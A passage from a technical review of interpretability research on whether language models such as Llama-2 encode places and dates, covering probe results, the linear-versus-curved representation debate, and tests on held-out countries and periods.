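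The Gini coefficient rose with model size for both countries and continents. Godey and colleagues conclude that larger models are more geographically biased, but this is true only in a relative sense. If a small model has errors of 4 and 8 for two countries and a larger model has errors of 1 and 3, the Gini coefficient rises from 0.17 to 0.25, even though both errors are smaller and the difference between them has halved.

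The errors were largest in Oceania, South Asia and South America. The scoring may explain part of the error in Oceania, because squared error in degrees heavily penalises a near miss across the 180° meridian. The disadvantage of southern places shrank slightly in larger models, even as the Gini coefficient rose.

To look for a cause of the location errors, Godey and colleagues counted country names in 3.5 million samples from the Pile, Pythia's training text, and found 15 million matches. More mentions were mildly correlated with smaller errors, but the correlation was not statistically significant for the smallest model. A place's population was not correlated with its error.

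They attribute the bias to the model's training text, but the probe could also contribute. The place names used to train the probe include about four times as many in Europe as in Africa, and ridge regression produces weights that fit the majority. Fitting a probe on equal numbers of places from each continent would help separate bias in the model from bias in the regression.

In contrast to the probing results, *Around the World in 24 Hours* (Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher, 2025) found no clear link between performance and region when it tested eight open chat models with 320,000 prompts about times and places, covering 289 cities in 217 countries. However, many of the questions involve time zones, which a model can often answer from the country alone, whereas a probe has to predict the location of each town.

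### Models newer than Llama-2

Few researchers seem to have repeated the full test on Llama 3, Qwen or Gemma. Garg, Barenholtz and *Pretty Linear Liars* all still used Llama-2-7B in 2026, and so did Modell, for release dates and American places. The closest to a replication on Llama 3 is the online post about Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its average error of about 860 km covers a different selection of places, so comparing it with the 760 km median for Llama-2-7B cannot show which model is more accurate.

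Several studies probe newer models for properties other than the dates of events and the locations of places. *The Other Mind* (2025) gives Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-70B pairs of years and fits linear probes to predict how far apart the two years are on various theoretical scales. This tests how models handle numbers in the prompt, and a model could do well without associating any person or event with a date.

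*Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) reports that a linear probe can recover the coordinates of points of interest, although a nonlinear probe is more accurate. A linear probe on the activations for two places predicted the distance between them with an R² of only 0.20. The low score is weak evidence against the model having an internal map, because distance is not a weighted sum of coordinates. A linear probe would struggle to predict it even if the activations encoded both positions perfectly.

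*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models in this group, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, using descriptions of Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London. Before any extra training, the models were poor at describing a location from its coordinates, and two of the three scored lower than descriptions drawn at random from the training set. Style may explain some of this, since wording that resembles a real listing scores higher. But when the researchers clustered the models' activations from before the extra training and plotted them on a map of Los Angeles, the clusters were scattered almost at random. This fits the weak New York result for Llama-2 but does not replicate it, because the probes were nonlinear and the inputs were not place names.

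*GPSBench* (2026) tests whether models can match coordinates to places when asked. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the country right 96.5% of the time and the city 23% of the time. The figures were 81.1% and 12.9% for GPT-5.1, and 73.2% and 0.8% for Qwen3-30B. Stronger models have appeared since, and a model may represent a location more precisely than it can state it. Still, a typical error of several hundred kilometres would produce this pattern, with the country usually right and the city usually wrong.

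### Ordering texts without a fitted regression

The largest commercial models do not expose their activations, so outsiders cannot probe them. Companies do sell access to embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used these vectors to order texts by date and places by position.

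Their method needs only a few labelled examples. To order speeches by date, they take *K* pairs, each with a late speech *p* and an early speech *q*, and add up the differences between their vectors:

*d* = Σ (*p* − *q*)

Each remaining speech gets a score equal to the cosine of the angle between its vector and *d*. A high score means the speech resembles the late examples more than the early ones. With *K* = 3, the method uses six dates, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark's probe for historical figures learns from about 30,000. The method puts the speeches in order but does not estimate their dates.

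They tested it on State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 and measured the result by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Voyage AI's voyage-lite-01 scored 0.79, putting about nine pairs in ten in the right order. OpenAI's ada-002 scored 0.59, or about eight in ten. Although the study is new, ada-002 dates from 2022, before Llama-2.

A speech is also a much easier input than a name because it mentions current events, people and sometimes the year itself. Feuerstein and colleagues report that the order remains when they mask such references, but they call this result preliminary and acknowledge that changes in topic and vocabulary could explain the order.

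The place results are closer to the earlier probing work because the input was only the name of a well-known place. With two pairs of examples and Google's text-embedding-004, the scores had a correlation of 0.80 with latitude and 0.94 with longitude. The squared correlations, 0.63 and 0.89, are the R² values the scores would reach after the best possible rescaling. That is impressive for so few labels, though the list contained famous sites, including some chosen as extreme points. The Statue of Liberty was still placed far from New York. Feuerstein and colleagues suggest that its many replicas, or the ordinary words in its name, may explain the error.

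They also tested whether the model represents longitude as a circle. They took the populated places in the world dataset with more than 2.5 million Wikipedia page views and divided them into three stretches, from Manhattan to Budapest, Budapest to Tokyo, and Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan, with a separate direction for each. The Pacific stretch gave the best order, with a τ of 0.85, against 0.79 and 0.45 for the other two. They take this as a sign that the representation may be circular. But there are few well-known cities in the middle of the Pacific, so a direction that only separated Asian and Australian cities from American ones would already put most pairs in the right order.

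## Is the information stored along straight lines or on curves?

Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that models represent space and time linearly, or "at the very least are linearly decodable". A date is linearly decodable if a weighted sum of an activation's numbers gives the date. Representing time linearly is a stronger claim, which means that the activations for successive dates lie along a straight line. This would make the dates linearly decodable, but dates can be linearly decodable even if their activations don't lie along a straight line.

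Suppose an activation had only two numbers, *x* and *x*², where *x* is a date measured from the middle of a period. The activations would lie on a parabola, but a probe with weight 1 on the first number and 0 on the second would recover every date exactly.

The shape matters because it determines what a weighted sum can compute besides the date. On a straight line, every weighted sum rises or falls steadily with the date, so none can be high for the 1980s and low for the decades on either side. On the parabola, weighting the first number by 0 and the second by −1 gives a sum that is highest in the middle of the period and lowest at both ends. If the curve bends through more dimensions, weighted sums can compute more functions of the date.

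### Linear and nonlinear probes

To test for linearity, Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted a small neural network to the same activations. It computes 256 weighted sums, replaces the negative ones with zero, and takes a weighted sum of the results:

prediction = *W*₂ · max(0, *W*₁*h* + *b*₁) + *b*₂

If the model stored locations or dates in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract, the nonlinear probe should do much better than ridge regression. The table shows how much R² on the test names changed when it replaced the linear probe.

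| Dataset | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | +0.016 | +0.020 | +0.015 |
| United States | +0.020 | −0.001 | +0.005 |
| New York City | −0.015 | −0.007 | −0.047 |
| Historical figures | −0.010 | +0.014 | +0.004 |
| Artworks | −0.042 | +0.002 | −0.001 |
| Headlines | −0.097 | +0.011 | −0.007 |

The nonlinear probe had a higher R² than the linear probe in nine of the eighteen comparisons, by at most 0.020. For world places with the 70B model, R² rose from 0.911 with the linear probe to 0.926 with the nonlinear one. For headlines with the 7B model, it fell from 0.564 to 0.467.

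The falls are weak evidence of linearity. The nonlinear probe can reproduce any weighted sum *s* with two of its 256 units, because max(0, *s*) − max(0, −*s*) = *s*. The best possible nonlinear probe is therefore at least as good as the best linear one, and a lower score means the fitting went wrong. The likely cause is overfitting, since the nonlinear probe for the 7B model has over a million weights, fitted on fewer than 28,400 headlines.

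The two large place datasets are more informative because the nonlinear probe mostly did at least as well as the linear one on them, yet gained little. But the gain for world places is consistent across model sizes, and at 70B the nonlinear probe explains about a sixth of the variance that the linear probe leaves unexplained. One possible reason is that longitude jumps at the 180° meridian, which a nonlinear probe can fit.

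Chen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. Neural network probes of several depths and widths consistently beat linear probes, by more on GPT-Neo than on DeBERTa-v2. Errors fell sharply as the networks got wider and then levelled off, and adding layers beyond about three barely helped. Chen and colleagues used different models from the Llama-2 experiments, averaged activations over a whole prompt, and trained the probes on distance over the Earth's surface. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that such flexible probes may overfit.

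Results elsewhere are mixed too. When Locatelli and colleagues probed image models for the locations of photographs, a network with one hidden layer gave no significant gain in R² over a linear probe for any model. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* reports a much larger gap in one of two models trained on local descriptions of a map, where linear probes explained 68% and 69% of the variance in the two coordinates and nonlinear probes explained 99%. So not every language model provides a good linear readout of position, which makes the Llama-2 result more interesting. But comparing linear and nonlinear probes tests only the weaker claim, that position can be read out linearly, and doesn't reveal the shape that the activations trace.

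### Letting the probe choose its target

An ordinary probe fits weights to predict a fixed target, such as the year. The Manifold Probe, which Modell introduced in May 2026, fits the weights and the target together, finding the functions of the year that a weighted sum predicts best. These could include the year itself, its square, or a bump centred on 1985.

The method treats each activation as the sum of two parts:

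*h* = φ(*z*) + everything else

where *z* is the date and φ(*z*) is the part of the activation that depends on it. As *z* runs from 1950 to 2020, φ(*z*) traces a curve. For places, *z* is a position and φ(*z*) traces a sheet. Researchers call such a curve or sheet a representation manifold.

To find the first function *f*, the probe minimises

Σ (*f*(*z*ᵢ) − *w* · *h*ᵢ − *b*)² + λ₁‖*w*‖² + λ₂ ∫ *f*″(*z*)² d*z*

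The first two terms are those of ridge regression, with *f*(*z*ᵢ) in place of the label and a constant *b*. The third penalises changes in the slope of *f*, which keeps *f* from wiggling to fit individual songs or books. Without further constraints, *f* = 0 with zero weights would minimise the loss with no error, so *f* must have mean 0 and variance 1 over the training names. Each later function must also be uncorrelated with the ones before it.

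To make the search manageable, Modell builds *f* from splines, which are cubic polynomials joined smoothly at fixed points called knots. The function is a sum of many fixed bumps, each covering a short stretch of years, with adjustable heights β. Modell uses 280 knots for dates and a 40 by 80 grid of knots for positions in the United States.

Let *Q* be the table that gives each bump's value at each training name's date, with the column averages subtracted. The target values are then *Q*β. For any choice of β, ridge regression supplies the best weights immediately, and its predictions are *PQ*β, where

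*P* = *A*(*A*ᵀ*A* + λ₁*I*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ

and *A* is the table of activations, also with its averages subtracted. That leaves only β to find. The quantity to minimise becomes βᵀ*M*β, with

*M* = *Q*ᵀ(*I* − *P*)*Q* + λ₂*S*

where *S* encodes the slope penalty. Minimising this while holding the variance of *f* at 1 is a generalised eigenvalue problem, a standard calculation in linear algebra:

*M*β = ν(*Q*ᵀ*Q*/*n*)β

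The solution with the smallest ν is the most predictable function, the one with the next smallest ν is the second most predictable, and so on. Modell generally prefers an equivalent procedure that alternates between two regressions, fitting *w* with *f* fixed and then *f* with *w* fixed, until neither changes. This makes it easy to choose suitable penalties along the way.

The weights *w* show how to read each function, but not where the curve lies. For that, a final regression runs in the other direction and predicts the activations from each function. It gives a direction *u*ₖ along which the average activation moves as *f*ₖ rises. The estimated curve is

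φ(*z*) = *u*₁*f*₁(*z*) + *u*₂*f*₂(*z*) + …

This method can test whether the date information lies along a straight line or a curve, which comparing linear and nonlinear probes could not do. If the date part of the activations lay along an evenly spaced straight line, the year itself would be the only function that scored above zero on the test names. Each additional function that scores above zero means the curve bends through another dimension.

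The derivation assumes that an entity's date is independent of everything else about it, which is probably not exactly true. Gurnee and Tegmark note that the types of entity in their data are unevenly distributed in time. If the songs tend to be newer than the books, the estimated curve will include some of the difference between songs and books.

### Decades and states

Modell applied the method to Llama-2-7B with 29,503 artworks and 17,381 places in the mainland United States, fitting on half of each list and testing on the other half. At every layer, the most predictable function of the release date was very close to the year itself, and its R² closely followed that of an ordinary ridge probe. This supports Gurnee and Tegmark's choice of target, since the method could have selected any smooth function of the date. But several other functions also scored above zero, so the activations do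 not lie along a straight line.

For American places, three functions were much more predictable than the rest, and the best of them had a higher R² than either latitude or longitude, so the usual map coordinates are apparently not the ones a linear probe can recover most accurately from this model. In both datasets, scores varied across layers much as they do for ordinary probes.

The unrotated functions are hard to interpret because many sets of functions describe the same curve, just as many pairs of axes describe the same plane. Modell therefore rotated them with Varimax, a technique for finding axes on which most values are close to zero. After rotation, the top five functions of time from layer 16 separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, and many of the top 32 functions of position picked out individual states.

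The rotated time functions have test R² values between 0.34 and 0.44, well below the score of about 0.8 for the year itself. Rotation spreads the predictable variance across the functions but leaves their average score roughly unchanged, so if the first unrotated function scored about 0.8, the other four must have averaged about 0.3. The bends are therefore real, but a probe predicts them much less accurately than the overall trend.

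The division into decades may partly result from the varimax rotation, which tends to turn any set of smooth waves into localised bumps. Five bumps spread over seventy years would each cover about fourteen years. Similarly, 32 patches covering the mainland United States would each be somewhat larger than an average state. Patches that closely followed state borders would be stronger evidence that the model groups places by state, but some of the place names contain their state, which could produce the same pattern.

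The Manifold Probe would also find state functions if the activations held only a yes-or-no feature for each state, and its smoothness penalty would blur the borders between states. It was not designed to rule out this possibility, and the place names used to train it come from the whole map.

Gurnee and Tegmark had conjectured that models use a "discretized hierarchical mesh", something between a smooth map and a list of memberships. The model would have reference points at several scales and represent each place as a combination of the nearest ones. Functions for decades and states would be consistent with this conjecture.

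The same ambiguity arises with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that these features can capture a curved shape in two ways. A small group can span the whole shape, or many can tile it, each covering one region. A feature for the 1980s could therefore cover one region of a continuous curve of dates, so finding it does not show that the model stores decades separately.

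Modell also changed the model's answers about release dates by shifting activations along the time curve. This is evidence that the model uses the information, but not that the information lies on a curve. The method's main practical limitation is that, for the largest models, it might need tens of thousands of labelled examples or a preliminary step to reduce the number of dimensions.

### Why word counts would produce waves

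A theory from Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explains why such curves might form. It starts from static word embeddings. Let *P*ᵢⱼ be the probability that words *i* and *j* occur together within a short window, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ their overall frequencies. Methods such as word2vec choose vectors whose products approximate

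*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

This is positive when two words occur together more often than chance would predict, and negative when they do so less often.

The central assumption is that *M*ᵢⱼ depends only on the gap between years *i* and *j*. Writers would then mention 1914 with 1918 about as often as 1954 with 1958, after adjusting for how common each year is. A table of these values for all pairs of years has the same number along each diagonal, so moving every year forward by one leaves it unchanged. Sines and cosines suit such a table because shifting either one gives a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency. The principal components of the embeddings, the directions along which they vary most, are therefore sine and cosine waves as functions of the year.

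For months, which repeat, the waves fit a whole number of times into the year, and the two slowest trace a circle. Historical years have a beginning and an end, so the calculation is harder. Karkada and colleagues rescale the period to run from −1 to 1 and assume that co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the gap, as exp(−gap/σ). The components then alternate between sines and cosines, with frequencies *k* that depend on σ. Each has amplitude

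√(2σ / (1 + σ²*k*²))

so the slowest waves are the largest. If co-occurrence falls off slowly compared with the whole period, *k* approaches π/2, π, 3π/2 and so on. Apart from an overall scale, the embedding of year *x* becomes

(sin(π*x*/2), ½ cos(π*x*), ⅓ sin(3π*x*/2), …)

### A nearly perfect linear readout of a curve

How well can a weighted sum of these waves recover *x*? Take *x* spread evenly over −1 to 1, and start with the first wave, *s* = sin(π*x*/2). Three averages are enough to find the answer. The average of *x*² is 1/3, the average of *s*² is 1/2, and the average of *x* times *s* is 4/π², or about 0.405. The best weight is 0.405 / 0.5 = 0.81, and

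R² = (4/π²)² / (1/2 × 1/3) = 96/π⁴ ≈ 0.986

The cosine adds nothing to R², because it has the same value at *x* and −*x*. The next sine, sin(3π*x*/2), adds 96/(81π⁴), or about 0.012, which brings R² to 0.998.

Suppose the period runs from 1900 to 2020. With only the first sine wave, the typical (root-mean-square) error is about four years. The largest errors are at the ends, where the probe predicts about 2009 for 2020. With both sine waves, the typical error is under two years, and the probe predicts 2014 for 2020.

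The embeddings nevertheless lie far from a straight line. Their variance along successive waves falls in the ratio 1 : 1/4 : 1/9 and so on, so the first wave accounts for about 61% of the total variance. Plotted against each other, the first two waves form a parabola, because cos(π*x*) = 1 − 2 sin²(π*x*/2). On the cosine component, 1900 and 2020 have the same value, and 1960 is at the opposite extreme.

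This example also shows why a nonlinear probe is a poor detector of curves. Even a perfect nonlinear readout of the first wave could improve R² by only 0.014. That gain would be easy to miss in real activations, where much of the error comes from other sources. Either a straight line or a gentle curve would therefore produce nearly equal scores for linear and nonlinear probes, like those in Llama-2.

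### From the theorem to real embeddings

Karkada and colleagues prove a general version of this result for points evenly spaced along a repeating sequence, or on a grid that wraps around at its edges. They fit a linear probe to only the *r* largest principal components and measure the error as a share of the coordinates' variance, which is 1 − R². If slower waves have larger amplitudes, then for a long sequence the best probe satisfies

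error ≤ 1.2 / (*r* − 1)

approximately. Some 13 components are enough to guarantee an R² of about 0.9. In two dimensions the bound shrinks only as 1/√*r*, and the same guarantee takes about 145 components.

The proof works because the best probe approximates the coordinate by adding up waves, and the error comes from the fast waves that are missing. The approximation is harder for a repeating sequence than for years because the coordinate jumps from 1 to −1 where the sequence starts again, as longitude does at the 180° meridian. Smooth waves approximate a jump badly. The first sine on a closed loop gives an R² of 0.61, compared with 0.986 in the example above.

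To test the prediction, Karkada and colleagues trained embeddings on English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They fitted linear probes to 60 randomly chosen years between 1900 and 2020, tested them on the remaining years, and repeated this 100 times. The error on the training years fell with the number of components at the predicted rate. Test error peaked at about 60 components, where the probe had as many weights as training years, and a ridge penalty removed the peak. Since years do not wrap around, the agreement supports the general idea more than the theorem itself.

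Their more direct evidence supports both the theory's assumption and the shape it predicts. In Wikipedia, how often two years co-occur does depend mainly on the gap between them, and it falls off roughly exponentially as the gap grows. Plotting pairs of principal components against each other gives the looping curves that the theory predicts, with kinks at the two world wars, where the symmetry breaks down because so many articles discuss those years. The theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves well, but usually not their absolute size.

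The theory covers only word embeddings, so the match with language models is empirical. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, prompts such as "In the year 1776" and found a similar curve. But they also found that years with the same last digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, have similar activations, because the model reads each digit as a separate token.

For geography, they used the 48 contiguous states and a model in which how often two states co-occur depends only on the distance between them. The predicted components vary slowly across the map, and the components of word embeddings and Gemma look similar. This evidence is weaker, because they chose the theoretical parameters by eye and judged the match qualitatively. They also dropped Gemma's first component because it mainly separated states with two-token names, like New York, from the rest.

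The geometry does not require the words to occur together. When Karkada and colleagues removed the co-occurrences between months from the statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" carried enough information to place the months, but number words like "seventeen", which have no season, did not.

That result helps to extend the theory from written years to dated entities. Few texts mention any given pair of historical figures together, but contemporaries share the vocabulary of their era, as Barenholtz argues. If that vocabulary depends on time with similar regularity, the representations of the names could also lie on a curve ordered by date. The theory would then explain a linear readout by word statistics alone. This affects how much such a readout can show about a world model.

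Real activations for names also contain much besides the date. When Gurnee and Tegmark limited their probes to the largest principal components, they found that the first several mostly separated types of entity, so the probes needed more than a few. As they added components, the Spearman correlation, which measures how well the predictions are ordered, rose much faster than R². They interpret this as a sign that the model represents time and space prominently but on its own scale, and that the probe needs more components to convert that scale into years and degrees.

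### Written years are a different case

Results about written years may not apply to entities such as albums, because a year like "1969" already contains the date, while the model has to recall when an album was released.

Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, study written dates from 1990 to 2024 in five languages. They define "temporal linearity" as the R² of a linear probe for the year, and find that it is the strongest predictor of accuracy on date problems in languages with plenty of training text. They interpret a high R² as a sign that years lie along an ordered axis, but years on a curve can also produce a high R². The curve in the worked example would score 0.986. The score is also informative only for years left out of the fit, because there are only 35 years and thousands of numbers per activation.

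Other research suggests that models space written years unevenly. *The Other Mind* asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. In most of them, the best description of the ratings was a logarithmic scale centred on a reference year, *R*. For two years *i* and *j* on the same side of it,

distance = |log|*R* − *i*| − log|*R* − *j*||

With *R* = 2025, the distance between 2005 and 2015 is log 20 − log 10, or 0.69. The distance between 1615 and 1625 is 0.025, about 28 times smaller. When the same figures appeared in the prompt as numbers instead of years, an ordinary logarithmic scale starting from zero fitted most models best.

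The researchers fixed *R* at 2025 rather than estimating it from this formula. In a separate check, they looked for the point where models rated neighbouring years as least similar. They found a reasonably clear point in five models, ranging from 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B to 2024 for GPT-4o. Three embedding models also placed years in the distant past and future close together, which suggests that the pattern comes partly from the training text.

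In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) found hints of something similar in GPT2-small, a much older model. Its activations for twentieth-century years appear to follow a logarithmic scale, with larger distances between recent years. This conflicts with the symmetry that Karkada and colleagues assume, in which equal gaps in time give equal distances at any point in history. The studies use different models and measures, so it isn't clear which description is more accurate, or whether each holds for some models.

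The release dates in Llama-2-7B show no obvious compression of this kind. A logarithmic scale centred on 2025 would be strongly curved between 1950 and 2020. The Manifold Probe could have selected such a function, but the one it ranked first was close to linear in the year. However, this result describes only the most readable direction. The distance between two activations depends on all the functions together, so albums released in 1955 and 1965 could still be closer together in the model than albums released in 2005 and 2015.

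## What happens with places and periods the probe was never trained on?

When researchers pick test places at random, most of them share a country with places in the training set, so a probe can score well on a British village by placing anything British in Britain. Leaving every British place out of the training set removes that shortcut, and the probe has to locate British places using only what it learned from other countries.

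The outcome depends on what the activations contain. In the extreme case that Gurnee and Tegmark describe, they contain only a yes-or-no feature for each country. If Britain is held out of training, its feature is zero for every training name, so ridge regression gives it a weight of zero and the probe predicts its constant for every British place. That constant is a point near the training mean, an average of the other countries' centres in which a country with *n* places has weight *n*/(*n* + λ).

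At the other extreme, the model represents latitude and longitude along two directions. Converting these to degrees takes only six numbers (four weights and two constants), and the other countries provide more than enough data to learn them. The probe should then predict locations in Britain for British places.

A model could also have features that several neighbouring countries share. Suppose three training countries share a regional feature and each lies 40° east of the training mean. With a light penalty, the probe assigns 30° to the regional feature and 10° to each country's own feature, because this split has the smallest sum of squared weights (30² + 3 × 10² = 1,200, compared with 1,600 if it assigns all 40° to the regional feature). The probe then places a fourth country in the region, absent from the training set, 30° east of the mean. The direction is right even though the activations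 contain no coordinates, but the distance is too short.

### Leaving out a country or a century

Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test on all six datasets. They left out one block at a time, refitted the probe, and measured the proximity error for the names in that block. The table gives the averages over blocks for Llama-2-70B.

| Dataset | Block | Error in the ordinary test | Error with the block left out |
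|---|---|---|---|
| World | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Artworks | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Errors for dates hardly change. Errors for places rise much more, and in New York they come close to 0.5, which Gurnee and Tegmark use as random performance. They conclude that generalisation suffers but is clearly better than random.

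That comparison is too generous, because a probe with no information can beat 0.5 by always guessing the middle. If the predictions for other names are spread evenly along a timeline, guessing the midpoint gives an average proximity error of 0.375. On an evenly filled disc, guessing the centre gives about 0.29. The real figure depends on the layout of each dataset, and it moves back toward 0.5 if the other predictions bunch near the mean, as they probably do in New York. For the world map, a model with only country features might score around 0.3. Country features alone probably can't explain the observed 0.164, which is well below that.

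An error of 0.164 is still large. Europe has about 30% of the places in Barenholtz's counts by continent. A probe that got only the continent right, and chose at random among the predictions there, would have an error of about 0.15 for European places and 0.04 for African ones. The average error for unseen countries is higher than both, so the probe must put many of them far from their true positions.

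Gurnee and Tegmark also plotted the predictions for each unseen country and state. The probe got the relative positions of these places right, as measured by the angle between the true and predicted centres, but not their absolute positions. Gurnee and Tegmark call this "weak evidence" that the model has learned spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert the model's coordinates into human ones. They add that yes-or-no features could still explain the result if those features form a hierarchy that doesn't follow country borders.

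This caution is justified, because shared regional features produce the same pattern in the example above. The failure on absolute position is also hard to reconcile with a simple map. If the model's map were flat, the conversion would be the same everywhere, and the probe would not need to memorise it country by country. That explanation works better if the map is curved or made of patches, so that the conversion changes from region to region.

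For historical figures, the rise of only 0.004 shows that the model does not rely on a separate, unrelated feature for each century. But the probe has usually been trained on data from both before and after the missing century. Someone who died in 1650 probably shares much vocabulary with people who died in 1590 and 1710, so the probe could date that person about as well from overlapping features for eras as from a timeline.

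### Leaving out a type of entity

A latitude probe might also combine one direction for the latitude of cities with another for the latitude of lakes. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one type of entity at a time out of the probe's training data. They did not do this for types that make up most of a dataset, such as populated places and songs.

For places the probe was not trained on, Llama-2-70B's average proximity error rose from 0.113 to 0.147 for the world, from 0.173 to 0.203 for the United States and from 0.266 to 0.322 for New York. For periods the probe was not trained on, the error stayed at 0.149 for historical figures but rose from 0.144 to 0.219 for headlines and from 0.159 to 0.271 for artworks, the largest increase. The increase for artworks was larger for the 70B model (0.112) than for the 7B model (0.081), although the 70B model had lower errors in both conditions.

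The Spearman correlation for artworks remained high, so the probe still put works of the unseen type in roughly the right order. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect a constant offset in the predicted dates, because songs, films and books are not evenly distributed over time. A probe fitted to songs and films could then order books correctly but date them all several years too early or too late.

These results are good evidence that different types of entity share directions for location and date. They do not help to show whether the model represents coordinates or only which country a place is in. Even if the probe's training data included no lakes in Finland, it included Finnish towns, and a feature for Finland would place a Finnish lake nearly as well as a coordinate would.

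### Leaving out a continent or several centuries

Barenholtz left out much larger blocks. For places, he left out each of five continents in turn, and for historical figures, each of five periods with nearly equal numbers of people. He chose layer 19 of 32 in advance so that no left-out name could influence the choice. He then calculated a single R² from the predictions for all five blocks.

For Llama-2-7B, R² fell from 0.89 on random splits to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude when whole groups were left out of training. For year of death, it fell from 0.78 to 0.19. Barenholtz concludes that none of the representations he tested generalises well to whole missing groups.

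The median error for year of death varies widely between periods. The table compares the two language models with GloVe, a set of static word embeddings.

| Deaths left out | Llama-2-7B | Pythia-2.8B | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 935 BC to 1150 | 509 years | 538 years | 644 years |
| 1151 to 1385 | 133 | 191 | 174 |
| 1386 to 1599 | 108 | 137 | 156 |
| 1600 to 1814 | 97 | 133 | 183 |
| 1815 to 2021 | 337 | 328 | 398 |
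| None (random split) | 101 | 139 | 174 |

For the three middle periods, the probe has training data on both sides and only has to interpolate. With Llama-2-7B, its errors there are 97 to 133 years, close to the 101 years on random splits. For the earliest and latest periods, it has to extrapolate beyond the dates in its training set, and the errors are three to five times as large.

Some middle periods are better tests than others. The period from 1386 to 1599 lies near the centre of the list, so always guessing the average of the other dates would probably also miss by only about a century. The period from 1600 to 1814 is a better test. The average of the remaining dates can't be much later than 1460, so a constant guess would typically miss by 250 years or more, whereas the probe's median error is 97 years. This is strong evidence that a probe trained on the surrounding periods can place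 people from a period left out of training.

Even when the probe extrapolates, it does better than guessing the same date for every event. When the latest period is left out of training, the average training date is at most about 1400, and guessing that date for the left-out events would typically be off by more than 500 years. The probe is typically off by 337 years, so its predictions move at least a third of the way from the average toward the correct dates.

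Llama-2-7B also has a clear advantage over static vectors on periods missing from the probe's training data. R² over these periods was 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and 0.11 for Pythia-2.8B, compared with −0.11 for GloVe, −0.16 for Word2Vec and −0.27 for the Wikipedia2Vec article vectors. On random splits, the article vectors had been almost as good as Llama-2-7B. The comparison is imperfect because only 63% of the figures have an article vector, but it suggests that the language model encodes something about dates that carries over to new periods better than what static vectors encode. Llama-2-7B has no such advantage for places. The article vectors scored −0.03 for latitude, well above Llama-2-7B's −0.22, and −0.68 for longitude, slightly below its −0.64.

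### What any regression would get wrong

A negative R² in this test doesn't necessarily mean that a probe is worse than useless. An R² of 0 is the score for always guessing the mean of all the test labels, which the probe never has. Leaving out a block of late dates makes the training mean earlier, and so further from the dates the probe has to predict.

*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) studied this effect for single omitted items and small random groups. With *N* labels whose mean is μ, omitting label *y* changes the training mean to (μ*N* − *y*)/(*N* − 1), so the higher the omitted label, the lower the training mean. In ridge regressions fitted to random data with nothing to learn, the median R² was −0.016 instead of 0. The bias was strongest in heavily regularised models, because their predictions stay closest to the training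 mean.

With whole blocks the shift is much larger. If there are five blocks of equal size, the training mean lies 5/4 as far from the missing block's average as the overall mean does. The squared distance is 25/16 as large, so a probe that always guesses its training mean scores

R² = −(9/16) × (share of the variance that lies between blocks)

For year of death that share is roughly 80%, which gives an R² of about −0.45, so Llama-2-7B's 0.19 is much better than it looks. For places, Barenholtz's counts and approximate centres for the continents give about −0.3 for latitude and −0.7 for longitude. Llama-2-7B scores only slightly above these values, so its probe does little better than a constant guess when a continent is missing from the training data.

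The ridge penalty explains why predictions fall back toward the mean. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, shows that the penalty multiplies the fit along each principal component of the training data by

*d*²/(*d*² + λ)

where *d*² measures how much the training activations vary along that component. If *d*² is a ninth of λ, only a tenth of the fit remains. The constant usually carries no penalty, so a prediction that loses its other contributions ends up at the training mean. Features that set the Americas apart from the rest of the world hardly vary once the American places are gone, and the probe has little data from which to learn their weights and a penalty that keeps those weights small.

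Probes can fail outside their training range even when the input fully determines the answer. Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, trained probes to recover integers between −500 and 500 from their embeddings and tested them on integers between −2,000 and 2,000. The probes were accurate within the training range and failed outside it for all six types of embedding. With Word2Vec, the predictions fell as the numbers rose, and with BERT they stayed near the largest training value. The probes also failed on models that process numbers character by character, so missing digits were not the cause.

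A curved representation could add to the extrapolation error, and Modell's results suggest that release dates in Llama-2-7B lie on a curve. But a gentle bend has a small effect. For the first wave in the theory of Karkada and colleagues, with years running from 1900 to 2020, a linear probe fitted to the whole period predicts about 2009 for 2020, and one fitted only to the years up to 1996 predicts about 2005. Karkada and colleagues chose the training years for their own probes at random from the whole period, so their experiments don't test this.

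### What the missing continents show

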